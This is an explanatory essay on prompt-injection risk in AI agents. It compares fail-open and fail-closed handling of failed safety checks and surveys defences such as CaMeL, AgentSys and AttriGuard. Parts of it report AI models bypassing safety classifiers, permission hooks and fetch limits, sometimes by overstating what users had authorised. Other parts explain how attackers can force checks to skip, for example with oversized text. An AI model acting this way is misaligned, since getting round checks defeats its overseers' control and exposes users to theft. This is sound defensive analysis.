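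Defenders of the view reply that few attackers get a hundred attempts. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know how the target agent works, and that each attempt makes detection more likely. Someone who plants instructions in the supplier's notes has to wait for the next invoice to see whether they worked. One invoice a month allows twelve attempts a year, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the formula gives about an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. But an attacker can target many victims at once. Anthropic's example is an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each email and 0.1% of the agents comply, the attacker can expect one success, and limiting attempts per company would not prevent it.

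The other reply is to add defences around the model. Suppose a probe catches nine in ten of the attacks that would have fooled the model. The success rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts reduces that chance to about 1%. This calculation assumes that attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the probe, and that the attacker doesn't adapt to both.

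Measured gains vary a lot. VentureBeat reports that two guardrails from Meta together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. It also cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where safeguards lowered the breach rate only from 78.6% to 57.1% against 200 attempts on the model operating a graphical screen. The number of attempts matters here too, because an attacker trying to steal a payment needs to succeed only once. In the Shade table, probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios broken at least once fell by less than half.

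Anthropic's coding agent therefore also has a classifier on outgoing tool calls, so an attack has to get past defences on both input and output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises developers to have ordinary code compare every tool call with what the user is authorised to do, and to require human approval for payments. Developers can also limit the actions that data can trigger. These precautions are sensible, but developers who take them are no longer relying on the model's training alone.

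### Failures that never reach the model

The code makes the payment unless the answer is "no match", and training the model to ignore instructions in data would not change that. After a timeout, the program pays without calling the model, so the model's resistance to injected instructions does not affect the outcome. The training also does not help with a false account number.

The habit of ignoring instructions in data doesn't settle what the model should do when it encounters a broken check. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the code that allows or blocks tool calls. Sometimes it did so by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying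 to finish the user's task, with no sign of a goal of its own.

The probes that improve the resistance figures can time out like any other check. If the program then passes the unchecked text to the model, the agent is only as resistant as it is with probes off. For Fable 5.1 under Shade's attack, that meant 31 broken scenarios instead of 18.

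## The view that an agent should continue when a check is unavailable

Some developers deliberately let their agents continue when a check fails or times out, because they expect a stopped agent to do more harm than an occasional unchecked response.

Checks can be expected to fail sometimes, because a check is often an API call itself and can fail in the same ways as any other. Model Armor, Google's service for screening the text that enters and leaves language models, accepts 1,200 queries a minute from each project by default, according to Google Cloud. A company with many agents could exceed that at busy times even when everything is working. Each check also typically takes 100–500 milliseconds, according to the documentation for the Google Workspace CLI, a command-line tool for Gmail, Drive and Calendar. A program with a short timeout will treat a slow answer as a failure.

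Almost all of the responses waiting for the check are harmless. If one in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, an agent that stops during an outage delays 9,999 harmless responses for each one the check might have caught.

When an agent stops, the people who depend on it bear the consequences. In June 2026, problems at Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, caused delays and failures for users of another company's document-writing agents (Templafy, *AI Services are impacted by an Azure Open AI services incident*, 2026). The fault was in the model service, but users would have noticed no difference if a required check had gone down instead.

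Checks can also stop legitimate work when they are running normally. In a support thread that Microsoft staff answered in February 2026, a user called JDA described an agent built for professional use that kept triggering a content filter. Rewriting the agent's instructions in clinical language helped only partly, because its search results still triggered the filter. If a company also blocks actions whenever a check is unavailable, outages will stop legitimate work in addition to these false alarms.

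### How often a check fails during a task

If a check is available a fraction $a$ of the time and failures are independent, the probability that at least one check is unavailable during a task of $n$ calls is $1 - a^n$. This is the same formula used for repeated attacks.

| Availability of the check | Ten-call task | Fifty-call task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

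A check with 99.9% availability is down for less than nine hours a year, but about one in twenty tasks that make fifty calls would encounter a failure. If the agent stops whenever the check is unavailable, a failure at the forty-ninth call can waste the work of the previous forty-eight. Some agents need two checks per call. Google's Agent Gateway, which controls the traffic between agents and outside systems, can screen both the agent's request and the response, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*. With two checks per call, about 9.5% of fifty-call tasks would encounter a failure.

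Real failures are only partly independent. Stray timeouts are mostly independent, and a retry usually succeeds. If each attempt fails one time in a thousand and the agent retries once, only about one in 20,000 fifty-call tasks will have a check that fails twice. During an outage the retry fails too, but the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. If all of a year's failures fell within one nine-hour outage, a task lasting a few minutes would have about a 0.1% chance of encountering it, however many calls it made. The 5% figure therefore overstates what a company would lose by having its agents stop when a check is unavailable, provided that they retry first.

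A better argument for continuing compares the attacks that get through during failures with those that get through anyway. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injected instructions when it runs, and the agent continues without it 0.1% of the time. The share of attacks that get past is

$$0.999 \times 0.10 + 0.001 \approx 0.1009,$$

or 10.09% instead of 10%. Operators already accept misses of this kind to avoid interrupting people. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends the setting that flags only near-certain violations for systems that prioritise "uninterrupted user interactions". For injection detection, it suggests starting at the high or medium setting to limit false alarms. An operator who has made that choice has little reason to stop all work over a gap about a hundred times smaller.

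This calculation holds only if attacks and failures are unrelated, which isn't the case if an attacker can wait for a failure or cause one. It also counts attacks rather than losses, and the better choice depends on how much harm a bad action would do compared with a delay. The invoice agent can usually wait, because paying an invoice an hour later costs nothing extra when it is due in thirty days. Stopping would do much more harm if the agent were sending tow trucks to stranded drivers.

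### What Google and Microsoft do

Google follows this view in its main platform for agents, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which can send a Gemini model's prompts and answers to Model Armor for screening. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is missing from the region, temporarily unreachable or in error. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened text. It still documented the behaviour in November 2026, and describes the integration as built for high availability.

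Google treats configuration mistakes differently. A request fails if it uses a template (a saved set of filters) that doesn't exist in the region. In blocking mode, the integration also continues to report permission and quota problems. This distinction is sensible because an outage ends without the customer's help, while a wrong permission leaves the check off until somebody corrects it. The rule about regions doesn't fit the distinction, however, because the absence of Model Armor from a region isn't a temporary outage, and an agent there could run unscreened every day.

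Microsoft made the same choice for Azure OpenAI. Its filters look for hateful, sexual and violent content and content about self-harm, and optional ones look for attacks, including instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, in a version from April 2026, explains that a request still completes if the filtering system is down or too slow. The reply has HTTP status 200. Its `finish_reason`, which would be `content_filter` if the filter had removed something, has an ordinary value. The only sign of trouble is an error inside another field:

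```
"finish_reason": "length",
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": { "code": "content_filter_error", ... }
}
```

Microsoft advises developers to look for this error object, but another Microsoft page, from November 2025, spells the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A developer who copies the wrong spelling will look for a field that never arrives, find no error and conclude that the filter ran. Microsoft's example of a clean reply contains no filtering details, so a program can't rely on confirmation that the filter ran.

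Continuing without the filter is easy to defend for a chatbot, because the usual harm is that someone reads something offensive. If an agent with a payment tool calls the same service and gets the same default, an unscreened instruction may cost money.

### Model Armor's result, field by field

Developers can also call Model Armor directly. The program then receives a structured result and decides for itself what to do. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* gives the fields:

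- `filterMatchState`, the overall finding, which is `MATCH_FOUND` or `NO_MATCH_FOUND`
- `invocationResult`, which is `SUCCESS` if all filters ran, `PARTIAL` if some skipped the text or failed, and `FAILURE` if all did
- `filterResults`, with an entry for each filter that has its own `matchState`, an `executionState` of `EXECUTION_SUCCESS` or `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, and optional `messageItems` that can explain a skip
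- `sanitizationMetadata`, which can hold an error code and message for the whole call

Apart from an unused "unspecified" value, the overall match field has two values, and neither means "not checked". Google defines `NO_MATCH_FOUND` to mean that no filter satisfied its matching criteria, and adds that the input therefore passed all filters. If no filter ran, it is still true that none found a match, but the input hasn't passed any of them.

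| What happened | `filterMatchState` | `invocationResult` | Conclusion from the match field alone | Conclusion from all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters ran and found nothing | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` | Clean | Clean |
| All filters ran and one found a match | `MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` | Flagged | Flagged |
| The injection filter skipped the text and the others found nothing | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `PARTIAL` | Clean | Not checked for injection |
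| No filter ran | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `FAILURE` | Clean | Not checked |

The last row follows from Google's definition. Even if Model Armor omitted the match field, a program that stops only on `MATCH_FOUND` would continue. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing software maker Promptfoo, advises developers to treat partial, failed and skipped results as "indeterminate rather than clean".

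Even `SUCCESS` covers only the filters that are switched on. If a template leaves out injection detection, the result can still be `SUCCESS` when all the remaining filters run. The sample result in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* has a separate entry, `pi_and_jailbreak`, for injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). A program that depends on injection detection has to find that entry and confirm that the filter ran.

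Model Armor's filters can also skip text because it is too long, even when nothing is broken. The injection filter has a limit of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 characters. For longer text, it returns `MATCH_FOUND` if it finds a match and otherwise returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, with a message that the text exceeded the limit, according to Google Cloud. The filter for sensitive data has a limit of 130,000 tokens, so a long supplier contract could pass the search for credit card numbers without a completed check for injected instructions, and the overall finding would be `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. Model Armor skips any file or text over 4 MB.

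Token limits undermine the assumption that attacks and failures are unrelated, because an attacker who writes a text can make it exceed the limit. A supplier's customer can't take Google's service offline but may be able to submit a very long document. If the agent continues after every skip, the document gets through without a completed check, even though Model Armor is working normally. Model Armor's streaming mode, which screens text in pieces as it arrives, has no token limit, so it avoids this kind of skip.

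When Google Cloud applies Model Armor to Google's own MCP servers, the service screens tool calls, their results and tool errors. It doesn't screen protocol errors, tool lists or resources (files and other data that a server offers). Because MCP allows clients to show protocol errors to the model, an agent could read an unscreened error message while its operator believes that screening is on.

### Three outcomes stored as two

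Programs often store a check's result in a true-or-false variable such as `flagged`. The check can pass the content, refuse it or fail to complete, but the variable has only two values. If the program sets `flagged` to true only on `MATCH_FOUND`, an incomplete check produces false, just as a pass does. Neither later code nor anyone reading a log of the variable can then tell a clean response from an unchecked one.

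It takes little code to keep the outcomes apart. Here `match` and `execution` come from the injection filter's own entry:

```
if match == "MATCH_FOUND":
    verdict = "refused"
elif match == "NO_MATCH_FOUND" and execution == "EXECUTION_SUCCESS":
    verdict = "passed"
else:
    verdict = "not checked"
```

If the program leaves both variables empty after a timeout or when the entry is missing, the verdict is "not checked". A developer who favours availability can still let the agent continue, and the program can record that the agent continued without a check.

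The distinction can get lost between two pieces of software, as in the Google Workspace CLI. The CLI can send an email or calendar entry through Model Armor before an agent reads it, but it acts only on `MATCH_FOUND`. Its documentation lists two values for the invocation result, `SUCCESS` and `ERROR`, while Google's reference lists `SUCCESS`, `PARTIAL` and `FAILURE`. A developer who relied on the CLI's list and stopped only on `ERROR` would miss both partial and complete failures.

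Customers can also choose in advance to ignore partial detector failures, using an optional setting that Google Cloud describes for Model Armor templates. Model Armor copies the setting into each result's metadata, so a later reader can at least see whether it was on.

### Defaults in other products

Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the service that called it has to do the blocking. For example, according to Bifrost's *Google Model Armor*, Google holds the filter template, while Bifrost, a gateway for language-model traffic, determines when to call Model Armor and blocks or rewrites the text based on the result. During the same outage, one company's software may therefore block text while another's lets it through, even if their templates are identical.

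Google uses both defaults. Its Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience product has a guardrail that uses a language model to check whether a user's input is safe. According to Google Cloud, if that model returns an error, the guardrail blocks the conversation unless the developer has set `FailOpen` to true. A custom policy has its own setting that overrides this one, so a developer who supplies a policy has to check that setting too. LangChain, a popular agent framework, has a component for calling Model Armor, *ModelArmorSanitizeResponseRunnable*, which also sets `fail_open` to false by default.

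If a call to Model Armor fails, the Google Workspace CLI writes a warning to its error stream and continues, which its documentation calls "graceful degradation". The documentation gives a denied permission as an example. In blocking mode, Google's agent platform would produce a configuration error for the same fault, but with the CLI, each email could reach the agent unscreened until someone reads the warnings and fixes the permission.

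Mend, a security company, offers a guardrail library that also continues by default when a guardrail crashes. The library sets `execution_failed` to true and `enforcement_triggered` to false, so a program that reads both fields can distinguish a crash from a pass. Developers can make the program stop instead by setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true. Mend's *Error handling* guide calls continuing "fail-safe" and stopping "fail-secure". Makers of electric door locks use the same terms. A fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out. Someone choosing a setting for a payment agent could easily think "fail-safe" means that the agent stops.

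These are documented choices, unlike the faults in agents' own code that turn a failed check into approval by accident.

### Finding unchecked responses afterwards

If an agent silently continues when a check is unavailable, the check could be off for months before anyone notices, because users see finished tasks and the operator sees normal status codes. Users would complain within minutes if the agent were blocked instead.

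Supporters of continuing can answer that logs show which responses went unchecked, and that a company can review them once the check is back. This review can take little work. A company that runs 100,000 checks a day at 99.9% availability would skip about 100 of them, and a program could put those responses through the same filter that evening.

The customer has to set up the records beforehand, though, because Model Armor discards the text after analysing it and stores nothing unless Cloud Logging, Google's log service, is turned on. Promptfoo points out that an ordinary reply on the agent platform doesn't prove that screening took place. Model Armor's own log may not help either, because the service can't record a request that never reached it. Google's suggested log query for its MCP servers looks for detections, so it would presumably return nothing whether screening found no threats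 or never ran. Promptfoo therefore recommends tracking skipped and failed screening separately from clean results.

In Agent Gateway, an operator can look for unscreened requests by comparing the gateway's records with Model Armor's log entries. Both include the trace ID that the gateway gives each request. If a request should have been screened but has no matching log entry, it probably went unchecked.

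The reviewer then needs the text of the response, which the program must have kept, and a record of everything the agent did afterwards. An instruction that arrived during a two-minute outage can still influence the agent an hour later. A second screening can identify the bad response, but the reviewer still has to check the later calls for damage.

Some of that damage is easy to repair, such as a misleading email summary, which the company can delete. Payments are harder to reverse. Suppose the bank-data service goes down at 10:00 and the agent pays the €4,800 at 10:02. At 11:00 the program repeats the check and gets "no match". The company now knows about the mistake but has to ask its bank to recall money that the recipient may already have moved.

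## The view that nothing should proceed without a completed check

If the program had held the payment until the bank-data service came back, the "no match" would have arrived at 11:00, while the €4,800 was still in the company's account. Some developers would require this for every action. The agent would proceed only after the required check returned a positive answer, and it would not treat an error, a timeout or a skipped check as permission.

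### Fail-safe defaults

The idea is older than the web. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. It refuses by default, and its rules state when to allow access. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. (They use "fail-safe" in the opposite sense to Mend, whose guardrail library continues after a crash.)

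The argument for this view is that developers make mistakes, and mistakes in rules that grant access are easier to notice than mistakes in rules that deny it. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse it, and people soon notice because they can't do their work. A faulty rule for denying access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed because normal use continues.

Suppose the bank-data company starts sending its answers in capital letters. A program that pays only on "match" stops paying anyone, and the accounts department finds out the same day. The failure is harder to notice in a program that pays on anything except "no match", because it now pays every invoice and nearly all of them are genuine. The books look normal until a thief sends a fraudulent invoice.

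Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of a large system will always fail to think some things through. For example, the bank-data company might introduce a third answer, "close match", for names that differ by a letter. The program that requires "match" would hold those payments until someone decides what to do, while the other program would pay them.

The rule that requires "match" also covers outages, since a missing answer isn't a match. Saltzer and Schroeder didn't regard their principles as absolute. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but they would want someone to review it carefully and account for the exception.

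### PolicyGuard

A recent design that fails closed comes from Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*. It screens what developers type to a coding agent, looking for passwords, personal data and company secrets before the text reaches the agent's model. It therefore checks outgoing prompts rather than API responses. But its check, a call to a language model, can fail like any other. The checking model reads a written policy of 106 lines and has to answer ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW. The program blocks the prompt if

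- no answer arrives within the time limit, which is ten seconds by default
- it can't parse the reply or find a decision in it
- the call ends in an API error, such as a network or login failure
- the decision isn't one of the three it knows

Park and colleagues justify this by comparing the two possible mistakes. Nobody can take back a leaked password, while a developer whose prompt is blocked for no reason only loses some time.

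In a test on 927 prompts, PolicyGuard missed 13 of the 368 it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). Half the answers took under 0.7 seconds and 95% under 2.4 seconds, so a ten-second limit should rarely cause a block.

Unreadable replies were a bigger problem. In 93 cases, about 10% of the total, the checking model didn't return valid JSON, and the program used a fallback method to extract a decision from the text. If it had blocked every prompt for which the reply wasn't valid JSON, it would have stopped many harmless ones. But a fallback that searches the text for the word ALLOW could find it in a sentence explaining why the model can't allow something. A better solution is a checking model that keeps to the format. Two of the other three models in the study, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned valid JSON every time, although both missed more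 of the sensitive prompts.

### AuthGuard-R

A robot that stops halfway through a movement may be holding something heavy or standing in a doorway, whereas blocking a prompt leaves everything as it was. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem in a design for robots whose actions are planned by a language model. An operator first approves a mission, which lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and rooms, any numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator signs the mission digitally so that later changes can be detected. The model then proposes actions, and ordinary code compares each one with the mission. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot acts only if both checks pass.

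In one example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The safety gate allows the trip because the robot could drive there without hitting anyone. But the operator's signature covers Station 101, so the authorisation gate blocks the new destination until the operator signs an update.

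AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, rejecting them if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state data is out of date or the checking code raises an error. If the gate itself crashes, the controller must not fall back on the model's unchecked proposal. Chepuri and Srivastava would prevent this by making the gate a compulsory part of the path to the motors.

The exceptions are a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. A separate policy authorises them in advance, each under narrow conditions, so the robot can still use them when it can't get permission for anything else.

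An attacker can exploit emergency permissions too. One of the study's attack types is a false emergency, in which a message tells the robot to stop, wait or return to base. In an early run, the gate accepted a return to base that it should have refused, because the mission didn't specify that the battery had to be low. The gate rejected the same action once the researchers added that condition. Saltzer and Schroeder claim that faulty permissions tend to refuse requests, but a permission that is too broad, like this one, can accept them.

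In 240 attack trials, two planning models proposed 109 actions that broke the mission, and the gate rejected all of them. In a separate test it accepted all seven legitimate actions, which matters because, as Chepuri and Srivastava point out, a gate that rejects everything is secure but useless. These trials tested the rules of a working gate, so they don't show how well the robot performs when the gate is down.

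### The break-even rule

Both designs depend on a judgment about costs. Suppose a check has failed and retrying hasn't helped. Stopping costs *C*, whether or not the response was harmless. Continuing costs nothing if the response is harmless and *L* if it is a successful attack. If the chance that this response is an attack is *a*, continuing costs *aL* on average. It is therefore cheaper only when

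$$aL < C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a < \frac{C}{L}.$$

In an invented example, a stop costs $2 in staff time and a successful attack costs $50,000. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 2/50,000, or 1 in 25,000. If one response in 10,000 is an attack, stopping all 10,000 costs $20,000, which is less than half the cost of the one attack.

The calculation so far assumes that every attack succeeds. If the model follows only one injected instruction in 100, the average loss from continuing is a hundred times smaller and the threshold rises to 1 in 250. If the check would have caught only 90% of attacks, stopping prevents only 90% of the loss, and the threshold rises again, to 1 in 225. An attack rate of one in 10,000 is well below that, so a company with a resistant model would save money by continuing. If a stop costs more than an attack, as it might for the agent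 that sends tow trucks, continuing is always cheaper.

However, *a* is the chance that a response is an attack given that its check failed to complete, because the rule applies only then. This equals the share of attacks among all responses only if checks fail equally often on attacks and on harmless responses. If an attacker can cause the failure, *a* may be far higher than that share.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the difference. Let $r$ be the share of attacks among all responses, $f_A$ the share of attacks on which the check fails, and $f_H$ the share of harmless responses on which it fails. Then

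$$a = \frac{r f_A}{r f_A + (1-r) f_H}.$$

Only the failure rate on attacks changes in the table. The base rate stays at one in 10,000, and the failure rate on harmless responses stays at 0.1%.

| Failure rate on attacks | Chance of an attack, given a failure | Average loss from continuing, if every attack succeeds | Average loss from continuing, if 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $0.05 |
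| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0.50 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 | $495 | $4.95 |
| 100% | about 1 in 11 | $4,546 | $45 |

Stopping costs $2 in each of the four cases, which is less than continuing costs if every attack succeeds. If one in 100 succeeds, continuing is cheaper as long as the check fails on less than about 4% of attacks. So even a resistant model doesn't justify continuing if attackers have much influence over when the check fails.

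A company can estimate *C* and *L* from its own records, but *a* is harder to estimate. The company can screen its unchecked responses later and count the attacks. If a sample of *n* responses contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit for *a* is about 3/*n*, by a standard statistical rule. Showing that *a* is below 1 in 25,000 would therefore take 75,000 responses without an attack. At 100 failed checks a day, collecting them would take two years, and the result would be weak evidence about an attacker who started afterwards. A threshold of 1 in 250 would require only 750 responses, which would take about a week to collect.

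### Stopping as a target

If an agent stops whenever a check fails, anyone who can make the check fail can stop the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder would count this as a security violation, since they list unauthorised denial of use alongside unauthorised release and modification of information. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise include attacks that only stop or delay a robot, and they acknowledge that their proofs don't cover attacks that flood the gate with requests.

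Supporters of this view reply that the same attacker could do more damage to an agent that continues without a completed check. Causing a failure would get an unchecked action through, whereas an agent that fails closed only loses time. With the figures above, the attacker would have to cause 25,000 stops to do as much damage as one successful attack, and the company would notice long before that. A thief also gains nothing from delaying a payment, though an extortionist might.

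This reply is weaker for long outages, because the harm from stopping grows over time. An hour's delay in paying an invoice does no harm, but after five weeks the company owes late fees and the supplier may have stopped delivering. An agent that fails closed therefore needs a way to hand work to a person, much as Chepuri and Srivastava's robot can call for help. A clerk could then phone the supplier on a number the company already had and confirm the account.

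### Checks that people switch off

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If a check keeps blocking legitimate work, staff may turn it off.

It doesn't take much of this to cancel the benefit of failing closed. If a detector is down for nine hours a year, an agent that continues without it is unprotected for those nine hours. An agent that stops is never unprotected, unless the staff get tired of the stoppages and switch the detector off. If they leave it off for more than nine hours a year, the company would have been better protected by letting the agent continue. (This assumes that attackers can't influence when the detector fails.)

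But checks that fail to complete may cause only a small part of the annoyance staff feel when their prompts are stopped. PolicyGuard wrongly stopped 3.0% of harmless prompts while it was working. If a check had 99.9% availability, stopping prompts during outages would add another 0.1%, so letting them through would remove only about one unnecessary stop in thirty. A company whose staff are losing patience would do better to reduce false alarms.

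Revising the policy to reduce false alarms can be quick. Seven of PolicyGuard's 17 false alarms were questions about procedure, such as how to replace API keys, and five more involved clearly labelled test data. The policy is plain text, so a security team could add a line about each kind. Park and colleagues' own revisions added ten lines and took about 15 minutes. The choice of checking model matters too. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stopped 14.7% of harmless prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8%. But Haiku missed 13.6% of the sensitive prompts, compared with 3.5% for the main model, so a company that chose it for its few false alarms would let more sensitive prompts through.

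### Agents that work around a refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a mistaken refusal quickly. An agent that is refused may look for another way to finish the task, so the fault can stay hidden.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models bypassed restrictions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given. In one case, a university's analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to complete the calculation. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around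 a length limit on their web-fetching tools. Anthropic had set that limit partly to block injection attacks, so the models were bypassing a security check.

Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. If an agent fails closed when a required check is down, its task is temporarily impossible, so failing closed may create the conditions for this behaviour. The cases don't show how often it happens, because Anthropic reported incidents, not a rate.

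Training can reduce the behaviour. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, but says training alone may not be enough. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case, though known cases are easier to stop than new ones.

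The program can also end the task instead of only refusing the action. A refusal alone leaves the loop running, so the model gets another turn to try something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

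A refusal also has to cover every route to the action. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, and it is why Chepuri and Srivastava put their gate between the model and the motors. Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool refuses to pay without a "match", but the agent also has a browser logged in to the company's bank. During an outage of the bank-data service, the agent could pay the invoice through the bank's website without triggering the payment tool's check. To prevent this, the company would have to log the browser out of the bank or put the same check in front of it.

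## The view that unverified data may inform but not direct

An agent that stops whenever a check fails loses the whole response, including the harmless parts. Some developers instead let the agent use an unverified response as information but give the response no authority to change what the agent does. The invoice agent may read the payment terms from the supplier's record, but nothing written there can make the agent send an email or change a password.

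Under this rule, an injection that a detector misses does less harm. Suppose it could previously cause a $50,000 theft, but now can at worst put a misleading line in a summary, which costs $500 to correct. If stopping still costs $2, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 250, rather than 1 in 25,000. The agent can then continue after many failed checks that would otherwise have justified stopping.

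Code outside the model can enforce the rule, and an attacker can't get past that code just by rewording a request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The second figure comes from a single handwritten attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

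Researchers have tried to limit how much returned text can direct an agent by extracting only the needed values, isolating the raw response, fixing the agent's plan in advance, and testing why the agent proposes a call.

### Extracting only the needed values

Tool Result Parsing, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, shortens a response before the agent reads it. When the agent decides to call a tool, the program prompts a model to specify the expected data, their format and their logical limits (an age between 0 and 120, for example). Once the response arrives, a model extracts the values that fit, and the program discards the rest. In the invoice case, the agent would receive an account number and payment terms but no notes.

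For text that the agent needs in full, such as an email to summarise, a second step called CheckTool passes the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the program either returns an error or has a model delete the words that triggered the call.

A model reads the raw text in both steps, so an injection could fool that model too. The required format is also specified in the model's prompt, which is a weaker safeguard than enforcing the format in code. With gpt-oss-120b, the strongest attack in the study succeeded 26.5% of the time without a defence, 4.5% with extraction and 0.5% with both steps.

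The extra processing also removes information the agent needs. Qwen3-32B completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 63.9% with extraction and 45.4% with both steps. When the extracting model could see the whole conversation, Qwen3-32B's completion rate with extraction rose to 72.2%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 38.1% to 25.8%.

### Isolating the raw response

AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, gives each raw response to a separate worker, a model with a fresh context. Before calling a tool, the main agent writes a short schema of the fields it needs, such as an account number stored as a string. After the tool runs, the program starts a worker and gives it the raw response, the schema and a list of earlier calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. The worker returns a JSON object, which the program adds to the main agent's context. The raw response is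 never added to that context, so an instruction in it can't influence the main agent's later decisions unless the worker copies it into the object.

A worker may need more tools to find what the main agent asked for. If it proposes a call that could change something, such as sending an email, a separate validator model compares the call with the user's request. The validator doesn't read raw responses, so injected text can reach it only through the arguments of the proposed call. If the validator rejects the call, a model deletes passages that look like instructions and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

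Isolation provides most of the protection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2% without the validator or the deletion step. The validator and deletion step without isolation cut it only to 8.6%.

The weak point is the text that the worker passes back. The program checks only that the answer parses as JSON, so the worker can depart from the schema. Even a field that follows the schema can contain a request, for example after a company name. When Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys against an automated attacker that rewrote its failed attempts, the overall attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 2.1%, and the rate in the banking tasks rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

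### Fixing the plan in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) decides what the agent may do before the agent fetches anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
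3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, it sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and only returns the value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

For the invoice, the program might look like this:

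```
record = get_supplier(name)                  # source: supplier API
account = extract("account number", record)  # source: supplier API
if check_account(name, account) == "match":  # source: bank-data API
    pay(account, 4800)
```

An instruction in the notes can reach only the quarantined model. At worst, that model returns the wrong account number, but it can't add an email-sending step to the program. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent makes only the tool calls laid out in a plan written from trusted text.

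Provenance tracking is meant to deal with wrong values by tagging each value, and everything computed from it, with its source. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment tool from accepting a recipient or an amount derived from untrusted data. Such rules rely on the property that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves this property for a small formal language that tracks labels.

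That rule would block every payment in the invoice program, because the account number always comes from the supplier API. The company has to decide which sources it will accept for an account number, and the tags can then enforce that decision. Nikolaou and colleagues also check such rules on every path through the plan before the agent makes any call, so the model can repair a bad plan before it wastes time or money.

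### Testing why the agent proposes a call

AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, lets the agent read responses in full and tests each call it then proposes. It keeps a second copy of the context, where a model has rewritten the tool results to sound less like commands. JSON becomes plain sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send the report. The agent's earlier actions are the same in both copies.

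The program then gives the agent's model the rewritten copy and has it generate the next step. If the model proposes the same call, the user's task presumably supports it, and the program lets it run. If the model no longer uses that tool, the program blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still serves the task.

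Suppose the supplier asks in its notes for an emailed confirmation, and the agent proposes to send one. In the rewritten copy, the request becomes a statement that the supplier would like a confirmation. Given this copy, the model probably won't propose an email, so the program blocks the one it proposed first.

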